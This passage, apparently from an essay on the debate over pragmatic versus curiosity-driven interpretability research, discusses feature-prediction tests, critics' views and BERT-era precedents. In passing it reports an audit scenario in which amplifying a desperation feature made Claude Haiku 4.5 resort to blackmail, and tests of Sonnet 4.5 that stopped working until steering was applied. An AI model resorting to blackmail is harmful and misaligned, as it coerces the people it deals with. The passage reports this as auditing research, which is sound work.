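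Anthropic has kept much of the older programme. Lindsey's list still includes basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training, and the team still breaks activations into learned features and traces how those features connect. The team increasingly tests these features by what someone can predict from them. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five features and asked which feature in each group would change a model's answer if they suppressed it. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random order averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a feature and the output words it makes more likely, and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one feeds into.

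The researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike, so this was a hard test. Still, the usual descriptions hardly beat chance at identifying which feature would change the model's behavior, which matters to auditors. In a blackmail scenario, for instance, there were several candidate features related to desperation. Strengthening one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The candidates' connections to later features had correctly indicated which one would have this effect.

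The two companies work somewhat differently. According to DeepMind's post, Lindsey's team follows its curiosity about a question until it works out what is going on, and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. DeepMind's researchers prefer to have a task in mind earlier and aim to review an exploratory project after about two weeks.

### Was the failure foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety because of doubts about the mechanistic approach. He blamed that approach's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

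By 2021, the BERT illusion and Antverg and Belinkov's tests of neuron rankings had shown how easily analyses of neurons can mislead. Critics on LessWrong were questioning the field's usefulness in 2023, before the largest investments in sparse autoencoders. In its post, DeepMind thanks a colleague, Rohin Shah, for "being right about many of these points well before we were". If researchers had listened to these critics, they might have compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes a year earlier.

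But the critics had better reason to doubt complete reverse engineering than to dismiss interpretability as a whole. When Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 stopped working, researchers who knew how to work with activations used a steering vector to get around the problem, though this method was closer to the research on controlling representations that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2023 than to anything in Circuits.

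### Do short-term tests crowd out understanding?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected from the opposite side, arguing in a reply to the post that curiosity drives the most important scientific advances and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. If he had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years, the horizon that DeepMind's team uses, he might have worked on something else. Ngo also sees a precedent in AI, where early researchers tried to understand cognition and their successors set that aside to improve scores that were easier to measure.

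*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, describes how a metric might come to decide which interpretability projects continue. Research can succeed by teaching people something about a model or by improving a chosen metric, and a project can easily do one without the other. Once the metric decides which projects continue, teaching people something no longer counts as a success in itself. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of handling activations while competing with people who only edit the prompt. The projects that win this competition survive, but they may not be the ones that taught people the most.

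Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it, though they report that their own team disagrees about how much. But they think there is already too much of it, because it is what researchers enjoy most. Their year of work on sparse autoencoders is reasonable evidence that researchers can pursue something they enjoy for a long time without learning whether it works.

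The two sides are closer on testing than they seem. Newton's theory made predictions that astronomers could check, and a correct prediction about a model would count as a proxy task by the standard in DeepMind's post. Ngo rejects choosing research by its expected usefulness. If companies fund only work they expect to be useful within 18 months, a prediction about something with no foreseeable use may never be tested, even if it is correct.

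### The same argument about BERT

Some of these ideas had come up before. Bastings and Filippova had argued for using existing saliency methods instead of attention, much as DeepMind later argued for trying simple methods first. But critics of BERT-era analysis mostly asked whether a finding was true of the model. Random-label controls, comparisons with untrained networks and amnesic probing all address that question, and a finding can pass all three without being useful.

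BERT-era researchers who offered practical advice were sometimes wrong. Linzen and colleagues made a concrete recommendation, backed by evidence, to train models explicitly on grammar, but larger models learned subject-verb agreement without it. Their experiments remained useful for testing models long after the recommendation became irrelevant.

The history of steering partly supports Ngo. Steering goes back to the word-vector arithmetic of 2013, twelve years before Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5. Nobody in 2013 could have justified the research by that application, which came too late to meet a ten-year deadline. However, Mikolov and colleagues did test their idea on thousands of analogies straight away.
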